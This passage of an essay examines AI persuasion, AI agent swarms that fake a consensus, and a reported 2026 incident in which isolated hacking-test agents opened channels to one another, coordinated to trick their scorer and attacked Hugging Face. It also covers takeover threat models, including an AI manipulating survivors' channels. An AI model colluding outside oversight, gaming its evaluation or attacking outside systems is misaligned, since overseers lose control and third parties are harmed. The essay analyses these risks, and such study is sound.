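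Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants made a new choice about four and a half months after the conversation. This fading would help a movement that needed lasting loyalty from its members, but it would help much less if one person who was only briefly persuaded could open a locked data centre or break a truce.

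### Swarms that fake a consensus

If an AI can make people believe that everyone else already agrees, it does not have to win the argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a "swarm" as a set of AI agents with lasting identities that pursue a shared aim across several platforms with little human oversight. The agents can vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions, which makes them harder to detect than older bots that posted the same text.

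Schroeder and colleagues warn that such a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus" by spreading one message through many communities and liking its own posts. This threatens the public signals that helped leaderless movements coordinate. Protesters in Hong Kong could see which proposals were popular on one forum, and protesters in Nepal chose a prime minister in an online vote. A swarm could push a fake proposal to the top of such a forum or outvote the real participants. It could also make a popular plan look hopeless, so that people who would have joined stay home.

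A swarm could also keep groups apart by giving each one a different version of events. Schroeder and colleagues add that people may accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. Survivors would then risk both errors described in the models of lying generals, trusting an impostor and expelling an honest member who disagreed with them.

These dangers are mostly predictions. Schroeder and colleagues call them conditional claims and expect the results to depend on how platforms work. They cite research on a Russian influence operation that people ran by hand on Twitter in 2016. 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says the components of AI swarms are already emerging, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

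An AI would also need a working network to fake a crowd. If it cut all communications, it would lose this tool, but if it left some channels open, survivors would have a chance to organise. It might leave open only the channels it could manipulate. Survivors could then use networks to pass on news but vote only at physical meetings of people who know one another, though this would slow decisions.

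### AI agents that organised themselves

Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate has some support from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began working together to trick the program that would score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

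The group had some structure, even though no one had put any of the agents in charge. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during the periods when it was active, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Most participants in Leavitt's circle groups never reached this level of organisation, although their experiment was much shorter and they could write only to their immediate neighbours.

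About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of the same research model. If Beam's idea that a shared outlook can replace a headquarters works anywhere, it should work among copies. Yet these agents still needed messages and coordinators, and METR reports that their coordination sometimes failed and led to conflicts. An AI's copies may therefore cooperate more readily than people do but still have some of the same coordination problems.

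The incident cannot show how likely a takeover is. The agents were trying to pass a test, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They were running on OpenAI's computers and did not have to protect their power supply or defeat people trying to shut them down. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and said these agents were often unreliable.

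Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, nevertheless drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the cheating by AIs known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She expected AI agents to be able to stay hidden inside an AI company within about six months, and thought this could eventually lead to control of the company and its future models. A reader doubted that most ways to seize power, such as a sudden robot coup, would be available that soon. Her "more than halfway" estimate concerns how far the agents' behaviour had moved towards large, deceptive projects, and there is no agreed scale for how much further a takeover would be.

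The end of the attack offers a weak test of whether removing coordinators can disable a group of AIs. Early on 12 July, many agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not have caused the drop, because many ordinary participants disappeared too and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. The group had also replaced one organiser earlier that week. The agent that set up the main message board shared its research with a newcomer working on the same task, and the newcomer took over much of the organising. The newcomer could do this within hours because it could read the board, whereas Solidarity's regional leaders had to find one another while hiding from the police.
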